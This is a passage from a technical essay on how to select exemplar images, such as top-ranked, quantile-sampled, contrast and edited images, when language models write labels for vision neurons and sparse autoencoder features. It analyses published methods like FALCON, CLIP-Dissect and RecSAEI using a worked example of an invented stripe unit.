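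So the top 20 images contain usable information about a typical neuron. But the five positive test images came from ranks 21 to 25, just below the ones the describer had already seen. For the invented stripe unit, those five would all be zebras, and a describer that had settled on "zebras" would get every answer right.

### How the strongest images mislead

The images at the very top of a ranking tend to be unusual. Write a unit's activation on an image as

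$$f = s + e,$$

where $s$ comes from the feature that the unit mainly responds to and $e$ comes from everything else in the picture. Sorting by $f$ favours images with a high $s$, but also images with a high $e$.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that $s$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, and that $e$ accounts for a fifth of the variance of $f$. The top 20 of 10,000 images then have activations averaging about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Since the correlation between $e$ and $f$ is $\sqrt{0.2}$, the incidental part $e$ of these activations averages $\sqrt{0.2} \times 3.2 \approx 1.4$ of its own standard deviations above its mean. For the top 20 of a million images, it averages 1.9. Real activations are rarely normal, so these numbers are rough, but they show how a bigger dataset can make the exemplars less typical.

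If one thing drives $e$, such as a grassy background, most of the top images will share it, and the describer can't tell that it is incidental. Removing near-duplicates helps when the images are copies or successive shots of one scene, but not when twenty different photographs all have grass in them.

Some published labels contain mistakes like this. Bai and colleagues show a unit that probably responds to animal ears, but their method's label left out the ears and included "resting". MILAN labelled one unit "athletes", while the person who described the same highlighted regions wrote "the crowd". The masks covered the right part of the picture, but the captioning model described its surroundings.

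Labels can also be too narrow. MILAN called one unit "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". Both descriptions were based on the same images, so the selection didn't cause the narrower label. The instructions to the describer can also narrow a label. Bai and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for one to five words that cover "most, not necessarily all" of what the captions share, so the label may not reflect a few odd images in the set.

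For other units, the images don't contain the broader description. Hernandez and colleagues introduce their method with a unit that responds to grass only when animals are nearby. Its strongest images can show grass and animals together, but not that grass alone leaves the unit inactive.

The invented stripe unit has the same problem. Its top 20 images in dataset A all show zebras, so the label is "zebras". But only 60 of the 1,000 images with activations clearly above zero show zebras, so the label fits 6% of them.

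Heatmaps would help a little, because they would probably highlight the zebras' coats and not the grass, which would rule out the background. But they couldn't separate zebras from stripes, because both are in the same part of the picture. A describer might still answer "stripes", especially with a prompt like the one Dravid and colleagues used, which lists striped patterns as an example of a feature that different objects can share. That would be a lucky guess, since a unit that responded only to zebras could have the same top 20 images.

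Increasing $k$ fixes this only when $k$ is very large. All of the top 50 images also show zebras. The first striped fabric appears at $k = 61$, and fabrics outnumber zebras only from $k = 121$, which is more images than studies typically show a describer. To include both in a set of 20, the researcher has to leave out some of the zebras.

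## Sampling across the activation range

One way to include other images is to sample from further down the ranking. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives a general reason for doing so: a very high activation threshold reveals only some of the concepts that a neuron recognises.

Researchers often call this quantile sampling, but the name can refer to at least three procedures, which produce very different exemplar sets.

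### Three procedures for the stripe unit

Suppose an image counts as active if the invented stripe unit's activation on it is at least 1. Dataset A then has 1,000 active images. The table shows the average contents of a 20-image set under each procedure, with top-k selection for comparison.

| Procedure | Zebras | Striped fabrics | Fences and blinds | Likely label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Top 20 images | 20 | 0 | 0 | "zebras" |
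| Random draws from all active images | 1.2 | 4.8 | 14 | "fences" or "parallel bars" |
| Random draws from the top tenth of active images | 12 | 8 | 0 | "zebras and striped fabric" |
| Equal draws from three equal-width activation intervals | about 7 | about 7 | about 7 | "stripes" |

Random draws give every active image the same 2% chance of selection, so each kind of image appears in the set about as often as it does among the active images, and fences and blinds dominate. Zebras produce the strongest response, but about 29% of sets drawn this way contain no zebra.

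Another version splits the active ranking into tenths and draws two images from each. Every tenth holds 100 images, so the averages stay the same, but the sets vary less. The top tenth has 60 zebras and 40 fabrics, so only about 16% of sets have no zebra.

A percentile band restricts the random draws to one part of the ranking. The researcher has to say what the percentage refers to, because the top tenth of the active images is ranks 1 to 100, while the top tenth of the whole dataset is all 1,000 active images, which brings back the 14 fences. A band can also start below the top. Ranks 101 to 300 contain only fabrics, and a describer that saw 20 of them would probably answer "striped fabric", which is as narrow as "zebras".

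The equal-width procedure divides the activation scale instead of the ranking. Three equal intervals between 1 and 10 run from 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 10, and here they happen to separate the fences, the fabrics and the zebras. If the researcher splits $n$ draws equally across $B$ intervals, an image in an interval with $N_b$ images has a chance of

$$\frac{n}{B\,N_b}$$

of selection. That is 11% for a zebra image and 1% for a fence image. The set shows the whole range of response strengths, but it gives no idea of how common each kind of image is. The researcher can make up for this by telling the describer how many images each interval contains.

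The result depends on where the intervals fall. With nine intervals of width 1, two are empty (3 to 4 and 7 to 8). Sharing the 20 draws among the other seven gives about 6 zebras, 9 fabrics and 6 fences.

A single outlier can distort the sample even more. If one image activated the unit at 28, the three intervals would run from 1 to 10, 10 to 19 and 19 to 28. The top interval would contain only that image, the middle interval would be empty, and the bottom interval would contain all the others. The set would then consist of the outlier and 19 random draws from the other images, mostly fences. Capping the scale at a high percentile of the active images' activations, and putting any image above the cap in the top interval, prevents this.

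All three procedures also need a lower limit. For an SAE feature, zero works as the limit only if the feature is sparse. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of SAE on embeddings of image patches. About half of the activations were above zero in the simplest kind, compared with 0.8% in the kind that picks features one at a time. If a feature is active on half of all patches, sampling at random from the patches that activate it is not much more informative than sampling at random from the dataset.

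### Even spacing by value or by count

Vision researchers studied intermediate activations before they used language models to describe neurons. In *Sampling the “Inverse Set” of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019) used optimisation to explore the inputs that excite a neuron to a chosen level. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) then compared two ways of choosing the levels.

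Dey and colleagues studied combinations of neurons. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each picture. They then used standard statistical methods to find a small number of directions that summarise how those activations vary. They picked 32 points along each direction and synthesised an image for each, adjusting the image until the layer's activations pointed the same way as that point.

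Spacing by value put the 32 points at equal distances between the lowest and highest values in the data. Spacing by count put the same share of the observed activations between each pair of neighbouring points. Dey and colleagues found that spacing by value gave the most informative pictures. Spacing by count over-sampled the region near zero, because most activations are at or near zero.

The same thing happens in dataset A. Spacing 20 images evenly by count over the whole ranking would select ranks 250, 750, 1,250 and so on, which gives one striped fabric, one fence and 18 images that barely activate the unit. Spacing them over the 1,000 active images gives one zebra, five fabrics and 14 fences, so the weakest responses still make up most of the set.

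This is useful evidence about spacing, but it doesn't show which method gives better labels, because Dey and colleagues had no measure of interpretability and judged the pictures by eye. Their synthetic pictures also avoid a problem with photographs. Two photographs that produce the same moderate activation may have little in common, since one may contain a faint version of what the unit detects and the other something different.

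*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, a later version of the work published in 2025, tests whether people can see any order in such a series. For AlexNet, another image classifier, 22 participants saw each series twice, once in the right order and once shuffled, and had to pick the one with a coherent transition from left to right. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) than with single neurons.

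A describer labelling an ordinary neuron can use images from across the activation range to learn how its response grows, but only if something visible changes between the images that activate it weakly and those that activate it strongly. For the stripe unit, the describer would have to notice some quality of the stripes that is strongest in zebras, such as contrast. If there is no such quality, the extra images can still show that the unit responds to several kinds of thing, but the describer learns nothing from their order.

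### How far down the ranking a label holds

Oikarinen and Weng checked whether CLIP-Dissect's labels still fit images beyond the few that activate a unit most strongly. For two networks, they took the units they considered most interpretable and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's ranking.

The labels matched the images from the top 0.1% quite well. In the top 1% and top 5%, many images showed things only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple features matched these images better than labels for objects and scenes did.

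Their explanation is that the probing dataset doesn't have many images of each high-level concept. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. If a concept has base rate $\rho$, and the band covers the top fraction $q$ of the dataset, then the share of images in the band that contain the concept is at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\rho}{q}\right).$$

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, so a neuron that detects one class perfectly would have only that class in the top 0.1% of images ranked by activation. The class could make up at most 10% of the top 1% and 2% of the top 5%. A random sample of 20 images would show the class 20 times if drawn from the top 0.1%, about twice from the top 1%, and usually not at all from the top 5%. If a neuron detects a colour that appears in a tenth of all photographs, every image in all three ranges could contain that colour.

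The researcher needs to know the activations in the wider bands before concluding from a poor match there that a label is wrong. If the unit's activation has dropped nearly to zero by rank 500, the images below that rank provide little information about the unit. If it is still at half its maximum, the label is probably incomplete. Percentile bands don't show this difference, because they depend only on the order of the images.

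The good match in the top 0.1% is also less impressive than it looks, because those images were among the ones CLIP-Dissect used to choose the labels. It used only the 100 strongest images for each unit, which include the entire top 0.1% of a 50,000-image dataset. Oikarinen and Weng judged the matches by eye and didn't make new labels from the wider bands. Their test shows that labels chosen from the strongest images often don't fit lower-ranked ones, but not that a describer would do better with lower-ranked images.

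Another of their experiments suggests that using the whole range can make labels much worse. CLIP-Dissect normally gives a weight of 0.998 to the image that activates a unit most strongly, reduces the weight slowly to 0.97 for the 100th image, and ignores the rest. When they instead chose the word whose CLIP scores had the highest cosine similarity to the unit's activations, every image in the dataset counted. The resulting labels adequately described only one of the eight units they displayed. They think this is probably because cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that don't activate the unit strongly. The two versions also use different formulas to score words, so the range of images may not explain the whole difference.

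### Captions paired with activation scores

When a set includes both strongly and weakly activating images, the describer needs to be given each image's activation. The images alone don't show, for example, that a zebra produced an activation of 10 and a fence an activation of 1.

Researchers working on language models dealt with this early, partly because of the form of their data. Even the passages that activate a unit most include a range of values, because the unit has a separate activation on each token (a word or part of a word). In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced an automated method in which a language model explains a neuron, then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a scale from 0 to 10. Huben and colleagues applied the method to SAE features in 2024, and Paulo and colleagues scaled it to millions of features in 2025.

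Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method to vision SAEs as follows:

1. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had LLaVA 1.5, an open multimodal model, caption each of the 16 squares. The prompt asked only about texture, shapes and colours.
2. For each SAE feature, they selected the 10 images with the highest activation, averaged over the squares.
3. They gave a language model the 80 captions from five of these images. Each caption came with the feature's activation on that square, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The model had to name the visual concept that causes high activation.
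4. They gave the model this label together with 160 new captions, from the other five images and from five random ones, and had it predict the activation on each square.
5. They computed the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested the three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three datasets, with up to 200 features in each combination. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The SAE that picks features one at a time gave the best results, with averages between 0.28 and 0.43. The simplest SAE averaged between 0.15 and 0.35. As a control, they shuffled the captions among the squares in one of these combinations, and the average fell from 0.35 to about −0.01.

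They also compared the language model with people on two features, branches and water. The participants saw the images themselves, with the activations simplified to low, medium and high. The model's correlation was 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while the 16 participants included in the analysis averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Most participants correctly identified branches and water, but the prediction task was harder for them.

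Participants' comments on the water feature show how much people can learn from graded activations. One participant noticed that the feature responded more strongly to more pronounced waves. Another saw a clear difference between the low and medium squares, but none between medium and high.

A describer that is given the scores may still not use all the evidence. One feature had an activation of 5 on a square with grass, 6 on a leaf, 3 on birds' feathers and 6 on a blue and white sky. The model's label described green vegetation and left out the sky, which had scored as high as the leaf. The label still had a correlation of 0.76 on the new captions. Captions also leave out some of what is in the images. Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the frequent terms in their labels were rather generic, and they point out that newer multimodal models could do both tasks directly from the images.

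The main limitation of this method for selecting images is that it covers a range of activations only across squares within the strongest images. If a researcher applied it to the stripe unit, all the images in step 3 would be of zebras. The scores would show, as a heatmap would, that the unit responds to the coat and not the grass, and a caption of a single square might well mention black and white stripes without mentioning a zebra. But the model would have no evidence about coloured fabrics or fences.

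Chiaburu and colleagues didn't compare their labels with labels made from the same captions without scores, so it is unknown how much the scores helped. The shuffled control shows that the captions carry information about the activations, but it doesn't measure the benefit of the scores, because the test would fail with mismatched captions however good the label was.

The researcher could easily combine the scores with the equal-width procedure by drawing about 7 zebras, 7 fabrics and 6 fences and printing the activation beneath each image. The describer would then have enough evidence for the label "parallel stripes, most strongly on zebras", whereas the same 20 images without activations would support only "parallel stripes".

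### When to widen the range

A wide range is most useful for units that respond to one simple and common feature. Such a unit's strongest images may share an object that has little to do with the unit, while the weaker ones show the same feature on other objects. The invented stripe unit has a close real counterpart in the first layer of a ResNet-152 classifier. CLIP-Dissect labelled that unit "zebra", but Oikarinen and Weng think it probably just detects stripes. Since simple features held up best in the wider bands, images from further down this unit's ranking would probably have included other striped things.

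For a unit that detects a rare object, a wide range includes many images without the object, which makes the label less specific. The bound $\rho/q$ means that if the researcher wants at least half of the images to show the object, the band can't be wider than twice the object's base rate. For a class with 50 images in 50,000, this is the top 0.2%, or 100 images. Drawing 20 of these at random still gives more variety than taking the top 20, and it stays in the part of the ranking where the object can be common.

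Beyond that point, the images may have nothing in common that a describer could name. The describer may then give a vague answer like "various objects", name whatever is most common in the set, or refuse to answer, as GPT-4V tended to do for Hoang and colleagues.

Spreading a fixed number of images over a wider range also leaves fewer for each part. With 20 images and three intervals, the describer sees only six or seven per interval, so widening the range is safer with a larger set.

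A researcher who doesn't know which kind of unit they have can label the intervals separately before mixing them. For a colour unit, the strong, middle and weak images should all get roughly the same label, so a mixed set is safe. For the stripe unit, the labels would be "zebras", "striped fabric" and "fences and blinds", which could reasonably be combined using a mixed set. If the strong images show pool tables and the weak ones show nothing recognisable, keeping the "pool tables" label and recording the activation below which it stops fitting is better.

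## Adding images that activate the unit weakly

Under every selection rule so far, the describer sees only images that activate the unit to some degree. These images can't separate properties that always occur together, as with Hernandez and colleagues' unit for grass near animals. An image of grass without an animal would help, because if the unit stays inactive, grass alone isn't enough to activate it.

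Heatmaps don't always solve this. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show two SAE features that activate on nearly the same images and the same regions, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that when a feature's strongest patches are scattered across the picture, the activation peaks are correlational evidence and not necessarily causal.

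### Random, matched and edited contrast images

The easiest contrast images to collect are random ones that don't activate the unit. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes each SAE feature from 50 samples. Half come from the top tenth of the feature's observed activations, and half are random samples where the feature's activation is zero.

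A variant uses the images with the lowest activations. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in the monkey visual system. It captions the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, then has Gemini 3.0 Pro identify what distinguishes the two sets of captions. If a unit's activation can go below zero, the lowest images may show what suppresses it. An SAE feature has no distinct set of lowest images, because its activation is zero on most of the dataset and never goes lower.

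Random contrast images rarely isolate the property that activates the unit. Dataset A has 9,000 images that barely activate the invented stripe unit, and only 200 of them show horses on grass. A random set of 20 contains 0.44 horse images on average, and about 64% of such sets contain none. From a set with no horses, the describer would learn that cars, cups and buildings barely activate the unit, which still leaves "zebras", "horse-like animals" and "animals on grassland" as possible labels.

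Matched contrast images resemble the exemplars as closely as possible but barely activate the unit. For the stripe unit, these are the horses on grass. Finding them requires a measure of similarity, and the probing dataset has to contain them. (Meissen and colleagues compared random contrast images with nearest neighbours directly.)

If the dataset has no suitable match, a researcher can generate an image or edit an existing one, for example by removing a zebra's stripes. An edited image gives the closest match, provided the edit changes only the intended feature. However, edited images may look unlike anything in the model's training data, so a low activation could result from the editing itself rather than from the missing feature.

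### How FALCON finds and uses contrast images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, built matched contrast images into FALCON, a method that labels a unit with a short list of words. They mostly applied it to the final layer of image models, using the ImageNet validation set as the probing dataset. Let $h_j$ be the model's output vector for image $j$, scaled to length 1, and $h_{ji}$ its entry for feature $i$. The procedure is as follows:

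1. Collect the strong images, $T_i = \{j : h_{ji} > \alpha\}$, and go on only if there are more than ten of them.
2. Crop each strong image to the region that affects the feature most, using GradCAM, a method that locates such regions from gradients.
3. For each crop, use CLIP to retrieve the five best-matching captions from LAION-400M, a large collection of image captions.
4. Extract the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from the captions, drop uninformative words such as "photo" and "background", and score the rest.
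5. Find the contrast images, and extract words from them in the same way but without cropping.
6. Delete from the label every word that the contrast images also produced.

The score in step 4 is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{q \in T_i} \max_{p}\, C^{w}_{q,p},$$

where $C^{w}_{q,p}$ is the CLIP similarity between image $q$ and its $p$th caption if that caption contains the word $w$, and zero if it doesn't. A word that appears in a caption for every strong image, each time with a similarity of 0.3, scores 0.3. If it appears for only half of the images, it scores 0.15. FALCON keeps words that score above about 0.08.

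Step 5 defines the contrast images as

$$L_i = \{j : h_{ji} < \epsilon,\;\; h_{j,V_i} \cdot h_\mu \geq \beta\}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the set of all features except $i$, and $h_\mu$ is the average output vector of the strong images over those other features. Kalibhat and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the feature's mean activation and $\beta$ to 0.7. A contrast image therefore activates the target feature less than average, but its values on the other features closely resemble those of a typical strong image.

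In one of their examples, the images that strongly activate a feature show komondors, large dogs with white corded coats. Before the contrast step, the words and scores are "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The contrast images also produce "white" and "dog", so FALCON deletes those two words and keeps the other four. A method that reported only the highest-scoring word would have labelled this feature "white".

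Suppose the captions of the 20 images that activate the stripe unit most strongly yield the words "zebra", "striped", "horse" and "grass". The captions of the weakly activating images, which show horses on grass, yield "horse" and "grass", so FALCON deletes those two words and keeps "zebra" and "striped".

A researcher can't use the contrast images to choose between the two remaining words, because the horse pictures contain neither zebras nor stripes. The striped fabrics show that the unit can activate without a zebra. A researcher may well need both contrast images, to rule out things that don't activate the unit, and images from further down the active range, to find other things that do.

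### Deleting words that are true of the unit

A contrast image shows that its contents are not sufficient to activate the unit. FALCON draws the stronger conclusion that they are irrelevant. The white dogs in the komondor example show that being a white dog isn't enough, but being white and being a dog could both still be necessary, so the feature might not respond to a black corded dog or to a mop.

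The problem is worst for units that respond to a combination. For the unit that responds to grass near animals, adding pictures of empty lawns would remove "grass" from the description and adding pictures of animals indoors would remove "animal", leaving nothing of a correct description.

A describer that writes sentences can avoid this by writing "grass, but only with animals nearby". It must be given both sets of images, with each set identified. A researcher who uses a word list could at least record the deleted words alongside the label.

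The threshold for "weak" activation also matters. The stripe unit's mean activation on dataset A is about 0.3, so FALCON's rule would exclude the fences and blinds, which activate it at 1 to 3, from the contrast set. A researcher who drew random contrast images from everything below 3 would include some of these images. Their captions might well mention stripes or parallel lines, and the deletion step would then remove the best word in the label. It is safer to leave out images with intermediate activations.

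Some features also have no matched contrast images. All the output vectors have length 1, so the similarity $h_{j,V_i} \cdot h_\mu$ can't exceed the length of $h_\mu$. The square of that length equals the average dot product between pairs of strong images over the other features. If that average is below $0.7^2 = 0.49$, no image in any dataset can reach $\beta = 0.7$. The strong images of a polysemantic unit may be too varied to reach that average, so the contrast step could be unavailable for the units that are hardest to label. Even when the strong images are alike, the dataset may lack a suitable match.

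### How many features FALCON covers, and how well

FALCON skips most features at step 1. Kalibhat and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 16 standard deviations above the mean of all the model's activations and counted the features that enough images activated above that threshold. They did this for several versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, all but one trained without class labels.

| Training method | Features with enough strong images |
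|---|---:|
| BYOL | 25.63% |
| SimCLR | 21.92% |
| MoCo | 17.70% |
| DINO | 16.66% |
| SimSiam | 8.00% |
| SwaV | 6.00% |
| Class labels | 0.68% |

The last figure is only about 14 of the network's 2,048 features. Having enough strongly activating images doesn't guarantee a label either, because some features respond strongly to pictures with nothing obvious in common. One DINO feature activates on both rockets and morel mushrooms, and another on toadstools and corals. Pictures that strongly activate both features show only mushroom textures, so Kalibhat and colleagues extended FALCON to label groups of features as well.

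Kalibhat and colleagues asked people to judge the six highest-ranked words for each feature. Participants saw the cropped images that activated the feature strongly, along with the contrast images, and picked the words that fit only the first group. For the top five words, the researchers report a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84.

The precision is reasonable evidence that most of the words were relevant. The recall is much less informative, because it covers only the relevant words among the six shown. Choosing any five of the six at random would give a recall of 0.83 on average, and a precision of 0.84. Words that FALCON had missed or deleted couldn't lower either the precision or the recall.

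In a second study, participants chose FALCON's description 86.4% of the time across 115 features, against 13.5% for MILAN and 0.1% for Network Dissection. They again saw both groups of images and had to choose the description that fitted only the strongly activating ones, which suits a method that uses contrast images to write its labels. Neither study tested FALCON without the contrast step, so we can't tell how much that step contributes.

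Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) got much worse results for FALCON in *CoSy*. They used a text-to-image model to turn each label into pictures and measured how often these activated the unit more than ordinary photographs did. On the layers of a small ResNet where FALCON could run, its labels scored an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. But FALCON's original settings left fewer than 50 units to label, so Kopf and colleagues relaxed its thresholds to include randomly chosen units, many of which FALCON would probably normally skip. The test also compares complete methods, so FALCON's low score could come from the captions it retrieves as easily as from its contrast images.

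### Experiments with and without contrast images

To measure the effect of contrast images, a test has to add them and change as little else as possible. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with people as the describers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed 23 participants photographs that strongly activate a channel of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants saw either one or nine strong images, with or without the same number of weak ones.

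Accuracy was 73% with one strong image and 91% with nine strong and nine weak images. Borowski and colleagues report improvements both from showing more images and from adding weak ones, so the 18-point gain combines two effects. Three participants said the weak images played an important role in their decisions.

For this experiment, Borowski and colleagues ranked photographs by the channel's values before the network sets negative ones to zero, and they took the weak images from the very bottom. The wrong answer in each test pair also came from the bottom, so it could resemble the weak images the participant had just seen.

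Gu and colleagues ran a much larger test with a multimodal model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of the participants. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the patch vectors of two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They did this for four datasets: ImageNet, Cars, and the bird datasets NABirds and CUB. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they removed features that were dead, active too often, or active mainly on backgrounds, then picked 1,000 of the rest at random.

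They then built five pairs of held-out images per feature. One image in each pair activated the feature strongly, and the other activated it less than 15% as much. The two also had to be more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, so that GPT-5.6-Terra couldn't rely on coarse differences. The model received some evidence about the feature and had to pick the image with the higher activation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

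The table gives its accuracy in per cent. The "Text" column uses a one-sentence label that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote from the strongest images. For the other columns, the model saw the images themselves. The contrast images are those with the lowest activations, and the edits are altered versions of the strongest images.

| Dataset and vision model | Text | Strongest images | Strongest and edits | Strongest and contrast | All three |
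|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
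| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding contrast images to those that activate the unit most strongly raised accuracy in every row. The gain was between 3.9 and 6.9 points across the bird and car datasets (6.7 for NABirds with DINOv3) and about 2 points on ImageNet.

One possible reason for the difference is that every NABirds image shows a bird, so any contrast image is already partly matched and rules out "bird" and much else that birds have in common. A contrast image from ImageNet could show almost anything. ImageNet features were also easier to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

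### Sampling error and the design of the test

Each accuracy in the table comes from 5,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.65 \text{ points},$$

and the difference between two such accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. But the five pairs for a feature aren't independent, because a model that has misunderstood the feature may get all five wrong. If they always stood or fell together, there would be only 1,000 real observations, and the standard error of a difference would be about 2 points.

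Even then, the gain of 6.7 points would be more than three standard errors, but the ImageNet gains could be noise. The standard error is probably somewhat smaller than in this worst case, because both conditions use the same pairs.

For labelling, what matters most is whether contrast images improve the text. Gu and colleagues tested this on 200 features from NABirds with DINOv3, with five pairs each:

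| Evidence | Accuracy with a text label | Accuracy with the images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strongest images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Strongest and edits | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Strongest and contrast | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Labels written using contrast images were 4.4 points more accurate. The standard error of this difference is about 2.1 points if all 1,000 pairs are independent and about 4.8 if the results for each feature's pairs are perfectly correlated. So the result is encouraging but far from conclusive by itself.

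Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of features matters a good deal. On 200 features from the same dataset and vision model, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 70.6% with only the strongest images, compared with 63.4% here. That 7.2-point gap is larger than the gain from contrast images in either column. Comparisons within one table are safer because every row uses the same features.

The design of the test may also favour contrast images. Each pair has one image that strongly activates the feature and one that barely activates it, which is the same distinction the contrast images illustrate. The gain might be smaller if the task were to pick which of two moderately activating images had the higher activation. Adding contrast images also gives the model more pictures, and the experiment has no control that adds the same number of strongly activating images instead.

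However, the two images in a test pair are much more alike than a strong image and an arbitrary contrast image, so the model couldn't have succeeded just by matching one of them to the contrast set. I think the gain on the bird and car datasets is real, though its size probably depends on this kind of test.

Gu and colleagues also scored the text labels with two measures that other researchers use. One is the CLIP similarity between a label and the strongly activating regions, and the other is the overlap between those regions and the places where an object detector finds what the label names. Whatever evidence went into the label, the CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 and the overlap score between 0.232 and 0.248.

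They conclude that these measures are too coarse for fine-grained features. Another, simpler reason to expect little change in the CLIP score is that if two properties occur together in every strongly activating image, a label that names the wrong one still fits those images. Only images that have one property without the other can reveal the mistake.

### Edited reconstructions

The edits in these tables come from Gu and colleagues' own method, which they call RecSAEI. It changes one SAE feature inside the vision model and then turns the result back into a picture. If $h_p$ is the vector for image patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ the activation of feature $k$ there, and $w_k$ the direction that the SAE associates with the feature, the new vector is

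$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. RecSAEI edits only the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's activation in the image, and always edits at least four patches. The edited vectors pass through the rest of the vision model, and a separate decoder reconstructs an image from them. The describer gets one reconstruction with the feature reduced and one with it increased.

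In one example, the strongest images and the contrast images suggested that a feature was related to pale tail feathers, but the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird's flight could also have explained the difference. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that colour was the explanation. For the stripe unit, a successful edit would fade the zebra's stripes without changing the animal's shape or the grass.

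Edits helped less than contrast images in all eight settings. When Gu and colleagues added edits to the strongest images and contrast images, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven settings and fell by 0.7 points for ImageNet with DINOv3. In the smaller experiment, edits improved accuracy when the model saw the images, but they did not improve the text label when it already drew on contrast images (67.3% without edits, 67.1% with them). Gu and colleagues suggest that one concise sentence can't hold the extra detail.

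The edits are also unreliable. When Gu and colleagues ran the reconstructed images through the vision model again, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The other edits might show the describer a visual change unrelated to the feature, so it is worth running this check and discarding edits that fail.

Features of the CLS token need an extra step because the decoder uses only patches. RecSAEI finds the patch features that most influence the target CLS feature and edits them together. This moved the target's activation in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. Editing the patches directly along the target's gradient was much less stable. At one strength, it lowered the target's activation in the reconstructed image instead of raising it, and the image was badly degraded.

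### Building a contrast set

It makes sense to start with contrast images from the existing dataset, because they need no extra model and gave the larger gains. A researcher can first add random ones and look at the label. If the label names several things that could easily be separated, such as an animal and its surroundings, the researcher can then search for images with near-zero activation that contain one without the other. Edited images are most useful when the dataset has no such images, or when the two properties occupy the same part of the picture.

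For the stripe unit, the researcher could add 6 horses on grass to the earlier set of about 7 zebras, 7 striped fabrics and 6 fences, again printing the activation beneath each image. The horses show that neither a horse's shape nor a grassy background is enough to activate the unit strongly, so "parallel stripes, most strongly on zebras" is the simplest label that fits all 26 images.

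## A direct comparison of selection rules on three image collections

Gu and colleagues included a feature's strongest images in every exemplar set. Meissen and colleagues varied the activation range as well as the contrast images, the number of images and their layout, and scored the resulting labels. No single combination of settings scored best on all three of their very different image collections. They presented the work at a 2026 ICLR workshop, where peer review is usually lighter than at the main conference.

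### The images, the features and the score

SynthFace has about 96,000 photorealistic faces made from 3D models. Hancock has microscope images of head and neck tumours, which Meissen and colleagues cut into small patches. BigEarthNet has satellite pictures of ten European countries. They used DINOv3 as the vision model for the faces and satellite pictures, and UNI2, a pathology model, for the tumour patches.

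They trained an SAE on each model's summary vectors and labelled its features, not the model's original neurons. GPT-4.1 was the describer for all three collections. For faces, they also tried Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They scored each label as follows:

1. They picked up to 100 held-out images that activate the feature and up to 100 that don't.
2. They gave GPT-4.1 the label and asked whether each image contains the concept.
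3. They compared the answers with the activations and computed an F1 score.

The tables below give the average F1 over all features, in per cent. Random guessing scores 50%. The published figures for individual features fit a version of F1 that is calculated separately for the active and inactive images, then averaged. On a balanced set like this, answering "yes" every time scores 33% in that version, compared with 67% under the usual definition.

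A label can therefore score below 50% just by being much too narrow or broad. One face feature, labeled "Old Wooden Interior Background", scored 43%, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 55%. Those figures are consistent with the judge detecting an old wooden interior in about 9 of 100 active images and in none of the inactive ones.

For the same reason, "zebras" would score only about 40% for the invented stripe unit, while "parallel stripes" could score 100%. The score counts activations of 1 and 10 as equally positive, so it measures how well a label fits the whole active range. Someone who cares only about a unit's strong responses might reasonably prefer a label with a lower score.

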